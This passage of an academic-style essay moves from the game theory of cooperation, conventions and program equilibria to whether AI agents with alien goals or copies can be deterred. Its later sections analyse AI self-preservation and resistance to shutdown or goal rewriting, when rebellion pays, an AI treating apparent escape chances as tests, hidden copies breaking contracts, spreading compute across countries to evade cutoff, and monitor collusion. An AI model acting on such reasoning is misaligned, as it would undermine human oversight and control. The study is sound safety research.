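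"Tit for tat", a more forgiving strategy, needs a higher δ to sustain cooperation. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The other player could exploit this by alternating between defection and cooperation, which yields 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This beats constant cooperation unless δ is at least 2/3. Cooperation also fails if both players know which round is the last, since neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, and therefore neither has one in the round before, and so on back to the first. Permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium at any value of δ, so a high enough δ makes lasting cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee that it will begin.

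The derivation rests on four assumptions about the players:

1. They are separate. Each makes its own choices and receives its own payoff.
2. Their preferences are stable, so that next year's payoffs matter in the same way as this year's.
3. Each can recognise a past partner and tell what that partner did.
4. Each gives enough weight to later payoffs.

The four conditions do not include guilt, fear or an understanding of rules. In humans, stable preferences and concern for the future are matters of psychology, while separateness comes from each person having their own body. Recognition is partly psychological, since people rely on a part of the brain that identifies faces, but an animal that never leaves its partner doesn't need to recognize it. Humans meet all four conditions so routinely that they are easy to overlook. A software agent could fail all four. Its owner might change its goals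 between rounds, run it under a new name, or delete it as soon as it has finished a task, and its partner might be a copy that aims for exactly the same outcome.

The dilemma depends on the assumption that the players' interests are separate. Suppose each player adds a fraction *r* of the other's payoff to its own. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*r* and defecting 5, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 2/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*r* and defecting 1 + *r*, so cooperating is better when *r* is above 1/4. Above 2/3 the dilemma disappears, and the players cooperate even if they will never meet again. Genetic relatedness acts roughly like this weight. Worker honeybees whose queen had mated once (*r* = 0.75) would cooperate unconditionally in this game, but those whose queen had mated ten times (*r* = 0.3) would still gain by defecting against a cooperator.

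### Strategies that nobody thinks of

The biologist John Maynard Smith adapted game theory to creatures that do not reason. In his version, payoffs are offspring, and animals inherit strategies instead of choosing them. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once almost the whole population follows it, no rare mutant with a different strategy does better. Selection then keeps the strategy in place, though no animal has compared it with the alternatives.

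Although defection is stable in a population of defectors, cooperation can start there if a few animals play tit for tat and meet one another often enough. If the chance of a further round is 0.9, two defectors get 10 each over the whole encounter, two tit-for-tat players get 30 each, and a tit-for-tat player that meets a defector gets 9. The tit-for-tat players do better than the defectors once more than one in 21 of their encounters is with each other. Animals that stay near where they were born could easily exceed that proportion.

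Biologists have applied this reasoning even to bacteria. A bacterium responds to chemicals around it, including those its neighbours release. It inherits these responses, and its behaviour affects how well its neighbours reproduce. That is enough to play a repeated game, though a bacterium cannot remember a complicated history or aim a toxin at the individual that wronged it. Creatures that cannot tell partners apart can instead keep the same partner. The green hydra, a tiny freshwater animal, passes algae to its young through the egg, and the partnership is stable. In two related species that do not pass on their algae this way, the algae reportedly behave like parasites. On coral reefs, small "cleaner" fish meet larger fish at fixed places and eat the parasites off them. Such partnerships seem to be absent from the open sea, where fish mix freely.

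The theory also predicts that a partner will start to harm its host when the two have less time left together. Gut bacteria that are normally harmless can contribute to a dangerous infection if a wound perforates the gut. This is only weak evidence for the prediction, because bacteria that spill into the rest of the body could do harm there without changing strategy. The hydras are better evidence, although three species make a very small sample.

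Selection can also settle coordination games. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studies signalling games, in which a sender knows something and a receiver has to act on it. Suppose a lookout sees either an eagle or a snake, and can bark or chirp. A companion hears the call and either hides under a bush, which is right for an eagle, or climbs a tree, which is right for a snake. Both gain if the companion chooses correctly. A code in which a bark means an eagle and a chirp means a snake would work as well as the reverse.

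Skyrms uses replicator dynamics, a model in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. If 55 per cent of listeners take a bark to mean an eagle, lookouts that bark at eagles succeed 55 per cent of the time, and those with the opposite code 45 per cent. Eagle-barkers multiply, and once they are in the majority, listeners who understand them multiply too, until everyone uses the same code. If the initial majorities had favoured the opposite code, everyone would have ended up using that one. In certain signalling games, almost every starting mixture leads to a working code, and Skyrms calls the choice of code "a matter of chance, not of salience".

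Some evidence suggests that people can arrive at codes in this way too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments with small groups found that human behaviour in several signalling games fits replicator dynamics well. In other experiments on communication, people adapt their expressions to particular partners, which suggests a larger role for reasoning.

### Conventions and common knowledge

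The philosopher David Lewis gave a much more demanding account of such arrangements in 1969. He defined a convention as a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation, where everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and has roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Each person must also prefer that everyone conform as long as nearly everyone does, and there must be an alternative that would have worked in the same way. Driving on the left meets these conditions.

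Lewis adds that all this must be common knowledge. Everyone must know it, know that everyone else knows it, know that everyone else knows that they know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credits him with the first full philosophical analysis of this idea. Common knowledge is easy to reach when people are at the same table, but harder at a distance. Suppose Ana texts Ben "Luigi's at eight" over a network that sometimes loses messages. Ben gets the text and replies, but he can't tell whether his reply arrived. If Ana confirms it, she can't tell whether her confirmation arrived. Each message that arrives adds only one layer of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can make the plan common knowledge.

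If conventions need common knowledge, bees cannot have them. A waggle dance in which the angle meant something else might have worked just as well, but no bee knows that, or knows what other bees know. Lewis's requirement seems too strong even for humans. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge argues that their language is still conventional because they could have learned another with similar effort. For him, whether a convention is arbitrary depends on the situation, not on what anyone believes. The economist Ken Binmore and others reject the common-knowledge condition. Millions of drivers keep to the left without working out what other drivers know about what they know.

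Given these objections, Lewis's definition describes only an unusually secure kind of convention, one that can guide people who reason about each other. For a convention to exist, it seems enough that each player does better by conforming when the others do.

Sugden objects to the idea that players could always learn such patterns from experience. Suppose two friends have met at Luigi's on three evenings, all of them rainy. One concludes that they meet at Luigi's, and the other that they meet there when it rains. Both conclusions fit the evidence, but the friends may miss each other on the next dry evening. To learn from the past, players must already agree about which patterns are worth continuing. Humans usually agree because they notice similar things. A mind with other senses might group the same evenings by a feature that humans don't notice.

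This objection is weaker against inherited behaviour, because selection favours whatever happens to work for lookouts and listeners, and nobody has to extrapolate. But selection and learning both take many encounters, so neither explains how strangers could coordinate the first time they meet.

### Guessing a stranger's frequency

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose noon at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such answers focal points. Their only advantage is that they stand out and that each player can expect them to stand out to the other. Wright (2020), in *Planck Frequencies as Schelling Points in SETI*, notes that an American television programme staged a similar game in 2006. The teams found each other within hours, at the Empire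 State Building and in Times Square, so different landmarks stood out even within one culture.

Critics have asked why salience should give anyone a reason to act. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert points out that noticing a conspicuous option doesn't help unless one can assume that others will choose it. New Yorkers can assume this because they share a lifetime of films and train journeys. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), the players lack this shared background. A civilisation that wants to send a radio signal to strangers must choose a frequency, and the strangers must guess which one to listen to. Both gain if they match, so this is a pure coordination game with billions of options.

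The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed an answer in a 1959 paper, later reprinted in the magazine Cosmic Search. Hydrogen gives off radio waves at 1,420 megahertz, and they called this a "unique, objective standard of frequency" that every observer in the universe must know. Schelling cited it as an interstellar focal point.

Wright tries a different starting point. In 1900 the physicist Max Planck built a set of units from constants of nature, and remarked that they would keep their meaning for "extraterrestrial and non-human cultures". They yield a natural frequency, but it is far too high for any telescope. Wright therefore multiplies it repeatedly by the fine-structure constant α, a pure number of about 1/137 that measures the strength of electromagnetism:

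ν = α*ⁿ*/(2π*t*ₚ),

where *t*ₚ is Planck's unit of time and *n* is a whole number. This gives a "comb" of widely spaced frequencies. At *n* = 13 it reaches visible light, and at *n* = 15 it reaches 26.158 gigahertz, within range of many radio telescopes.

Wright acknowledges that the comb depends on many human choices. Physicists often divide Planck's constant by 2π to simplify their equations, and using the undivided constant gives other frequencies. Another species might scale by a number other than α, or define α from the charge of a quark, which is a third of an electron's. The sender and receiver are also moving, which shifts the frequency, so they need to agree on what to measure their motion against. Wright lists four alternative combs and finds no strong argument that his is better than earlier proposals. An astronomer might consider the lines everyone observes the obvious choice,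 while a theoretical physicist might prefer the constants behind them.

Shared physics gives both sides the same facts, but the same facts may not stand out to both. According to *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (2026), each side must understand what is prominent and know that the other understands it too.

More searching can make up for less agreement. Suppose a sender and a receiver choose at random from the same list of a hundred candidate frequencies. If each picks one, the chance of a match is 1 per cent. If each picks ten, the chance of at least one match is 67 per cent, and if the receiver can listen to all hundred, the sender's choice no longer matters. Radio astronomy has moved in this direction. Wright notes that one modern instrument searches billions of frequencies at once, and he suggests looking for combs with any spacing.

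Recent searches therefore use focal points more for direction and timing than for frequency. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (Sheikh, Hort and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of the spot in the sky directly opposite the Sun. Anyone living in that direction would see the Earth cross the middle of the Sun's face, and might choose that moment to send a signal, after correcting for the time light takes to arrive. The researchers chose their frequencies for practical reasons, such as avoiding interference. Three nights of pilot observations in 2023 found nothing. This is very weak evidence about whether the focal point is a good one, because the observations covered a small part of the sky, and silence could mean either that nobody is there or that somebody chose differently.

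Other proposals change what each side has to guess. In *A Dual-Burst Geometrical Prescription for Concurrent Signaling* (2026), both sides use two bright cosmic bursts to work out when and where to send signals and search for them, but they still have to pick the same two bursts. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) adds that if civilisations kept time by pulsars, spinning stars that pulse as regularly as a clock, no moment would be special.

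### Programs that read each other

A program can read another program's source code before acting. People can sign contracts and make promises, but they can't inspect each other's minds to see what the other person will do.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to play a single round on their behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, both could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Each program compares its own text with the other's, finds them identical and cooperates, so both players get 3. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. Because cooperation doesn't depend on a second round, it works at any value of δ, and neither player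 has to recognise the other from an earlier meeting.

The same device can support unequal outcomes as well as fair cooperation. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it to, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, the programs might let one player defect half the time while the other always cooperates, giving them average payoffs of 4 and 1.5. The disadvantaged player would still do worse by submitting a different program, because the penalty would leave it with at most 1.

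The identical-text program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a change as irrelevant as an added comment would make two copies defect against each other. If two engineers had the same idea but worked separately, their programs would almost certainly fail to cooperate, and programs written by engineers on different planets would have no chance.

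A program could instead ask what the other will do. If it finds out by running the other program, and the other does the same, neither ever finishes. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoid this with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When FairBot meets another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other, but they do cooperate. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

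1. If a proof of *P* existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
2. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the programs' own proof system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, a system that can prove this sentence about *P* can also prove *P*.
4. A proof of *P* therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

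Löb's theorem does not make everything provable, because for most statements the system cannot prove the sentence in step 2. It can prove that sentence for FairBot's cooperation because FairBot's code makes its cooperation depend on a proof. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. It does cooperate with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system.

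FairBot cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though it could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore design PrudentBot, which also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. They defend exploiting unconditional cooperators with the example of a cold virus. You could see the virus as "cooperating" by not mutating into something worse, but that is no reason to go out and spread it. They admit the example is a joke, but it shows that almost anything can count as a player if one describes its options generously enough.

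Simulation can also work if the program sometimes cooperates without simulating its opponent. Suppose a program does this 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent's play against it and copies the opponent's move. Two such programs simulate each other about 20 layers deep on average. Eventually one layer cooperates without simulating, and every layer above copies it. A player who always defects against this program gets an average of only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that programs of this general type are relatively robust, because they respond the same way to any two opponents that behave alike.

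These results all assume that each side sees the other's real code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) relax this assumption in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, using computer-checked proofs. In their model, a program receives partial information about its opponent, such as the family of programs it belongs to. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, program equilibria without randomisation produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. Testing the opponent beforehand doesn't help if the opponent can tell a test from the real encounter, because it can cooperate in the test and defect afterwards. In their experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They see this as both a benefit and a danger,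 since AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use transparency to collude.

Duclaux and colleagues also show what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation plays one that cooperates unless it can prove defection. The programs are identical except that the two actions are swapped. The proof system treats the names of the actions symmetrically, so any proof one program finds has a mirror image of the same length for the other, and the two must take opposite actions. The first program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. It gets 5 and the second gets 0, so cooperating by default is exploitable between programs that can read each other.

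Exchanging code removes the temptation to cheat, but players still have to choose between equilibria. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining problems without solving those problems. Three programs could read one another's code perfectly and still fail to agree on how to divide a prize. They might settle on equal shares, but only if equal shares stood out to all of them. Someone also has to guarantee that the programs run the code they show and have enough time to complete proofs that may be very long.

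### Where other players need a substitute

The payoff tables, the definition of an equilibrium and the threshold for δ apply to any players that fit the assumptions. Players come to fit them in different ways.

| What coordination may need | How humans usually supply it | A possible substitute | Where the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of past partners | Faces, names and memory | Staying with one partner or in one place | Players that move freely or can change their identity |
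| A reason not to cheat now | Concern for later payoffs | Inherited strategies, or readable source code | A single meeting in which neither side can verify the other's code |
| Confidence about what others will do | Shared experience and common knowledge | A pattern that selection has built up | First encounters |
| The same sense of what stands out | Shared culture | Shared physics and a very wide search | More options than anyone can search |

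Separate players have no comparable substitute, because the theory cannot be applied until somebody has decided who the players are. Copied minds on the magnesium planet that all want to save the same forest count as one player with many bodies, while copies of a miser count as many players, even if their source code differs only in the number of the account where each puts its money.

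## Can an agent be deterred if it has alien goals or can be copied?

The players in a payoff table don't have to be kind, and the German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought the same was true of citizens. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that even "a nation of devils" could establish a state if they had understanding, in reply to people who held that a republic would need a population of angels. The devils all need laws to survive, but each would secretly like to exempt himself. Their constitution has to set their selfish aims against one another, so that in public they behave as if they had no such aims. Kant thought this was possible without making anyone morally better.

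Deterrence is one way to do it. A devil who is thinking of breaking a law compares what he would gain with what he expects to lose, and the law deters him when

chance of sanction × loss > gain.

Suppose a tram ticket costs 3 euros and the fine for travelling without one is 60 euros. A devil will buy a ticket if he thinks the chance of meeting an inspector is above 5 per cent. The loss and the gain both have to be things he cares about, so the fine has no effect on a devil with no use for money.

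For the condition to hold, the agent must value something that others can take away. It needs enough foresight to connect the offence with the loss. And the agent, or someone it cares about, must still exist to bear the loss. Kant's "understanding" covers only the foresight. The rest comes from his assumptions that the devils want to survive and that each is a single being with a future. A devil willing to die to ruin everyone else, like a member of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, falls outside Kant's claim.

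### Would an alien mind have anything to lose?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. A highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom expects that an extraterrestrial produced by evolution would care about things like food, injury and offspring, but an artificial mind might care about none of them.

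He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a Tuesday. The man could still be an excellent planner. A judge who sentenced offenders to be flogged on a Tuesday would not deter him, and would have to know about this indifference to understand why.

The main reason to think that an agent with strange goals can still be threatened is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, and acquiring resources. Even if the sand-counter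 doesn't fear death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could then count no more sand. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people don't have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would cause trouble that got in the way of their other aims. Tax filing is also a good example of deterrence working on people who want very different things.

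Convergence helps deterrence, because an agent that wants resources can be threatened with losing them. Writers on AI usually treat convergence as a danger, since such an agent might take our resources.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky reached a similar conclusion about extraterrestrials by a different argument. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he argues that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials. It has to decide how to use them, so it needs some idea of a goal and some way of keeping accounts. It would probably also discover arithmetic. Minsky and a student once examined the few thousand simplest Turing machines, which are abstract computers defined by short lists of rules. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops, and all those that did anything interesting were counting.

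Minsky calls his arguments "very weak", and accepts that they may apply only to minds still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. Benford and Benford strengthen the point about scarcity. Even a civilisation with an army of robots has a finite number of them, so it must still choose which tasks are worth doing. Aliens would therefore probably have to ration their resources, but we can't infer from this what they would use them for, or whether they would risk everything on a single attack.

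### How far do different goals converge?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests how much rationality alone would shape the choices of a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. Each possible outcome gets a score for how much Sia would like it, and no outcome is more likely than another to score well. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is then as likely to prefer one as the other, even if only one keeps her alive. Gallow finds only three general biases, which are that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that allow her more choices later.

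A simple case shows where the second bias comes from. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are *a* with her old desires, *b* with her old desires, and *a* with new ones. If her scores for these outcomes come independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite. Two of the three involve keeping her desires, so she keeps them with probability 2/3.

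The bias towards having later choices is different from a wish to survive. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives the roulette, she faces the same choice again. More possible plans begin with roulette, so random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), objects that an action promotes a goal only relative to some alternative. Enormous resources serve almost any goal better than no resources, but moderate resources serve many goals just as well as enormous ones. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin suggests that if every agent had a guaranteed basic income, few would face a choice between extreme wealth and nothing.

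Both criticisms weaken the claim that any superintelligence would want to seize everything, but neither shows that the agents we are likely to meet would be indifferent to survival or resources. Minds come from evolution, training or design, and Gallow accepts that training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to do it. An agent that wants to count as much sand as possible benefits from every extra hour of running. Agents can also want power to different degrees. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors.

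If the critics are right, AI is less dangerous but also harder to deter by general rules. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others always has something to lose, but a stranger may not be able to guess what it is. If Sia wants only to dance the Macarena, the authorities would have to find that out before they could deter her by threatening her ability to dance. When agents with different goals need the same means, one kind of sanction works on many of them, as fines do on humans.

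*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the idea may be of limited use for prediction, since observers can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. It is a better guide to agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Those agents would also be the hardest for others to punish.

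### A certain share or a chance of everything

Whether an agent that wants resources will fight for them depends partly on how much it values each extra unit. Suppose an agent can keep the peace and have 1 per cent of all resources for certain, or attack and have a 10 per cent chance of getting everything and a 90 per cent chance of getting nothing. The table compares four agents, with the value of having everything set at 1 (or almost exactly 1, for the last agent).

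| Value of a share *s* | Value of 1% for certain | Value of a 10% chance of everything | What the agent does | Certain share worth as much as a 50% chance of everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.01 | 0.10 | Gambles | 50% |
| √*s* | 0.10 | 0.10 | Indifferent | 25% |
| ∛*s* | 0.22 | 0.10 | Keeps the peace | 12.5% |
| 1 − e^(−100*s*) | 0.63 | 0.10 | Keeps the peace | 0.7% |

The first agent values resources linearly, so the last unit is worth as much to it as the first. The others are sated more quickly. All four might have the same goal, whether that is making paperclips or curing diseases. A linear agent with a kind goal would gamble just as readily as one with a pointless goal, because the choice depends on the shape of the value function, not on what the resources are for. An agent that cares only about having everything would also gamble, and no offer of a partial share could dissuade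 it.

More generally, let *U*(peace), *U*(success) and *U*(failure) be the values of keeping the peace, winning and losing. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is greater than

[*U*(peace) − *U*(failure)] / [*U*(success) − *U*(failure)].

If losing is no worse than keeping the peace, this threshold is zero, and any chance of success is worth taking. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that an AI with unwanted goals is currently in this position. If it openly pursued those goals, people would quickly modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by rebelling. Harsher punishment would help only if there were some way to make the AI's position worse, and the alternative is to make peace more attractive.

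Shulman (2010) had already proposed, in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, that if we can't build reliably safe systems, we might at least build ones whose demands are easy to satisfy. Forethought recommends paying AI systems for their work and training them so that extra resources matter less to them the more they have. It suggests that most people feel this way about wealth, which may largely explain why so few try to seize world power.

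In Forethought's main example, an AI values *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), which can never exceed 1. It has a 50 per cent chance of rebelling successfully, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that humans will pay what they promise. A promise of about $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that is about 10 cents a day. If the AI were 90 per cent sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. If it thought payment no more likely than a successful rebellion, no sum would be enough, because even unlimited wealth is worth at most 1 to it.

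Making an AI too easily satisfied can leave it unlikely to rebel but willing to steal small sums, because it cares very little about larger ones. Suppose it can steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success, or cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Forethought's example AI cooperates, but one about eight times as averse to risk would steal the $10.

Forethought accepts that payments would not restrain an AI that was almost certain it could win, but hopes to make deals first with less powerful systems, including earlier versions of the same AI. While still in training, an AI may suspect that an apparent chance to rebel is a test, which makes rebellion less attractive. If only one such chance in a hundred were real, the AI's expected gain from rebelling would be a hundredth as large.

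### Who bears the loss when minds can be copied?

Rewarding or punishing an agent also assumes we can tell who the agent is. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), argue that many of our moral and political practices rest on facts about human nature that may not hold for digital minds. A human has one body and one life, and can't quickly make an adult copy of themselves.

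Suppose an agent runs as 1,000 copies, each earning $10 a day for a shared goal, and one of them steals $500. The police are certain to catch and delete the thief, but the others can replace it the next day, so the group gains $500 and loses $10. Deletion would deter a copy that cared mainly about its own survival, but not one that cared mainly about the shared goal. A $600 fine on the group's account would deter the second kind of copy, as would switching off all the copies for a day, which would cost the group $10,000.

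Bostrom's 2012 paper explains why an artificial agent might not mind being deleted. If it can switch bodies or make exact duplicates, preserving any one copy may matter little to its goal. Advanced software agents might also swap memories and download skills, which would make a population of them more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate people. Bostrom suggests that for some purposes it might be better to identify agents by their final values. This would help police predict who will cooperate with whom, but it is a poor basis for blame, because two strangers who both want to save the same forest are not responsible for each other's crimes.

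Backups reduce the loss further. If an agent saves itself every hour, destroying the running version erases at most an hour of its work and memories. The police could threaten to punish the backup too, which might deter a thief that cared about it. But a backup made before the thief planned the theft has no memory of the crime and never decided to commit it. Punishing that backup could still be effective enforcement on the functional reading, but on the normative reading it is hard to see what the backup is responsible for.

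Merging makes it harder to hold an agent responsible, even when everyone agrees on what happened. Suppose a thief merges with an honest mind, and the result has the memories of both. The thief's debts could pass to the merged mind, as a company's debts usually pass to the firm that absorbs it. Otherwise, merging would be an easy way to escape them. Imprisoning the merged mind is harder to justify, because half of its past belongs to a mind that did nothing wrong.

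An agent that can edit itself might remove its dislike of a punishment. A burglar who could delete his fear of prison, for example, would be harder to deter. But this only works if the fear is separate from his goal. If he steals because he loves money and the penalty is a large fine, he would have to stop loving money to stop minding the fine, and then he would have no reason to steal. Self-editing is therefore a weaker defense against sanctions that take away the means to a goal than against sanctions that rely on discomfort.

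An agent that can edit its own goals can also make its promises more reliable. Bostrom points out that it could make keeping its earlier commitments a final goal and let others verify the change. Humans can't offer such strong assurance, though programs that read each other's code can do something similar. But the agent might hide an unedited copy of itself, which would break the contract that the edited copy signed. A partner would therefore have to check every copy or make all of them liable.

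When AIs can own property, the cost of securing their cooperation depends largely on whether copies care about one another. Forethought calculates that 10 cents a day could secure the cooperation of a million copies if each is happy for any of them to receive the money. If each cares only about its own pay, they would need $100,000 a day. Forethought recommends paying every copy, since nobody can be sure which kind of AI they have. Paying every copy is affordable when the copies are workers, but it would be disastrous for a basic income of the kind Sharadin mentions. If 100 minds share a fund of $1 million equally, each gets $10,000. If one of them then makes 900 copies, it and its copies collect $901,000. The fund would be safer if copies had to divide the original's share, or if anyone who made a copy had to provide for it.

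Votes raise the same difficulty. Under one person, one vote, a faction that could copy itself could win any election. Splitting one vote among the copies would prevent this at first, but copies that live apart for years may become as different as siblings, and then it would seem unfair to give each only a fraction of a vote. A rule based on how different the copies had become would be fairer than one based on the date of copying, but harder to apply, because someone would have to measure the difference and the copies would have a motive to exaggerate it.

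### Is rewriting an offender enforcement?

The authorities might rewrite an artificial offender's goals so that it no longer wants to offend, instead of punishing it. This would be more reliable than prison, and it is enforcement in the broad biological sense because it reduces selfish behaviour.

The threat of rewriting an agent's goals can work as an ordinary deterrent. An agent that wants to count sand has a reason to avoid becoming one that doesn't, because less sand would be counted. Bostrom thinks that for software agents this reason is in a sense more fundamental than survival, and of the instrumental goals Bostrom lists, Gallow finds the most support for keeping one's desires. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to protect their goals. If that is right, some perfectly rational agents would not mind being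 rewritten, and the threat would have no effect on them.

A threat to rewrite an agent's goals leaves the decision to the agent, which can weigh the penalty and obey. Carrying out the threat removes the agent's reasons for offending without giving it any reason to obey. Bostrom suggests that for minds that can swap bodies and memories, keeping the same goals may be a key part of survival. By that standard, a complete rewrite destroys the offender and replaces it with a law-abiding mind that can't be held responsible for the crime.

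Removing a stolen password from an AI's memory is like confiscating a burglar's tools, because it leaves the agent the same. Giving the AI a stronger dislike of theft, with its consent and its other aims intact, is closer to therapy. The more a change replaces the agent's ultimate goals, the less sense it makes to call the change enforcement of a rule. A government that could rewrite its subjects at will would hardly need rules to govern them, and they would have little protection from it.

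### Could rights give AI systems something to lose?

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that the law could make peace the rational choice. They model humans and AI systems with conflicting goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma. By default, each side does better by disabling the other, although a conflict would badly harm both. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which companies already have. The two sides could then make many small trades over time, and attacking would mean losing future trades. A right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would do little to change these incentives, because it would not give an AI a way to pursue its goals peacefully.

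Kant similarly expected the "spirit of trade" to restrain states sooner or later. In the formula above, economic rights raise the value of peace. They also make milder sanctions possible. An AI that owns nothing can't pay a fine, so the authorities have few options between a warning and deletion. They could fine an AI with a bank account in proportion to its offence.

The proposal is weakest against agents that value resources linearly. If such an agent has a 10 per cent chance of taking everything, peace is worthwhile only if trade would bring it more than 10 per cent of everything. Rights might also make later attacks more likely to succeed, because an AI could spend its earnings on computers, allies or weapons. Forethought raises this worry about very large payments, but the worry also applies to trading profits. Small payments to easily satisfied agents avoid this problem, so the two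 proposals would work better together than separately.

Another objection is that trade might stop being worth much to the AI. Economists usually reply that even a partner who is worse at everything can be useful by doing the tasks where the gap is smallest. This is true, but the benefit could still be worth less than the land and energy the weaker partner uses. An AI that could replace all human workers might gain more by taking those resources than by continuing to trade.

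Humans would also have to keep their side of the bargain. A legislature that grants rights can repeal them, and an AI that expects this has less reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein's proposal partly guards against this, because humans would lose the profits from trade if they broke the agreement. That protection lasts only while trade with AI systems is worth more to humans than what humans could take from those systems. A company's promise to treat its AI well has no such protection if the company would save money by breaking it.

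### Enforcement through energy and information

A more direct proposal is to control the resources that machines need to run and act. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Wiles (2026) describes legal rules written as code that a machine can execute, and argues that enforcement ultimately consists of control over energy and information. Prisons restrict both for humans. For machines, energy means electricity and computing time, and information means access to data, networks, and the motors and other devices that let a machine act.

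Wiles thinks these penalties could be more finely graded and easier to reverse than human ones. An AI might lose some of its allowance of electricity or computing time for a small offence. The equivalent of a life sentence would be to switch it off, and if the conviction was wrong, someone could switch it on again. Outsiders can also measure how much computing an AI has used, even if they can't follow its reasoning.

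Cutting a machine's power stops it from acting, whatever its goals and even if it has none. The threat of a cut can also deter the machine, but only if it has a use for the power and expects to lose it. An agent trying to calculate as many digits of pi as possible would lose roughly a fifth of a day's digits if it lost a fifth of that day's computing time. The threat would not deter an agent that had already finished its only task. Because a power cut would still stop such an agent, the proposal assumes less about its subjects than ordinary deterrence does, as long as the authorities can cut the power.

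Wiles's example avoids the question of what the machine cares about by penalising the company that made it. He imagines a robot guard dog called Fluffy, made by a company run entirely by AI systems. Under the contract, Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the house at night, and if it fails, the company receives a poor rating. Fluffy may be unable to value a rating, and its owner could replace it with an identical robot. The company is a better target for the penalty because it has a reputation and future customers. Similarly, the $600 fine on the group of copies works because the account outlasts any one of them.

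Wiles notes that his plan assumes the power outlets stay under human control. Copying makes that assumption harder to satisfy. If an AI rents equal amounts of computing power in ten countries, any one country can cut off only a tenth of it, and the AI may be able to rent more elsewhere. The other nine governments would have to act too, and each might prefer to keep a paying customer. Deterring the AI would depend on whether these governments could coordinate.

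## What do groups of present-day AI agents show?

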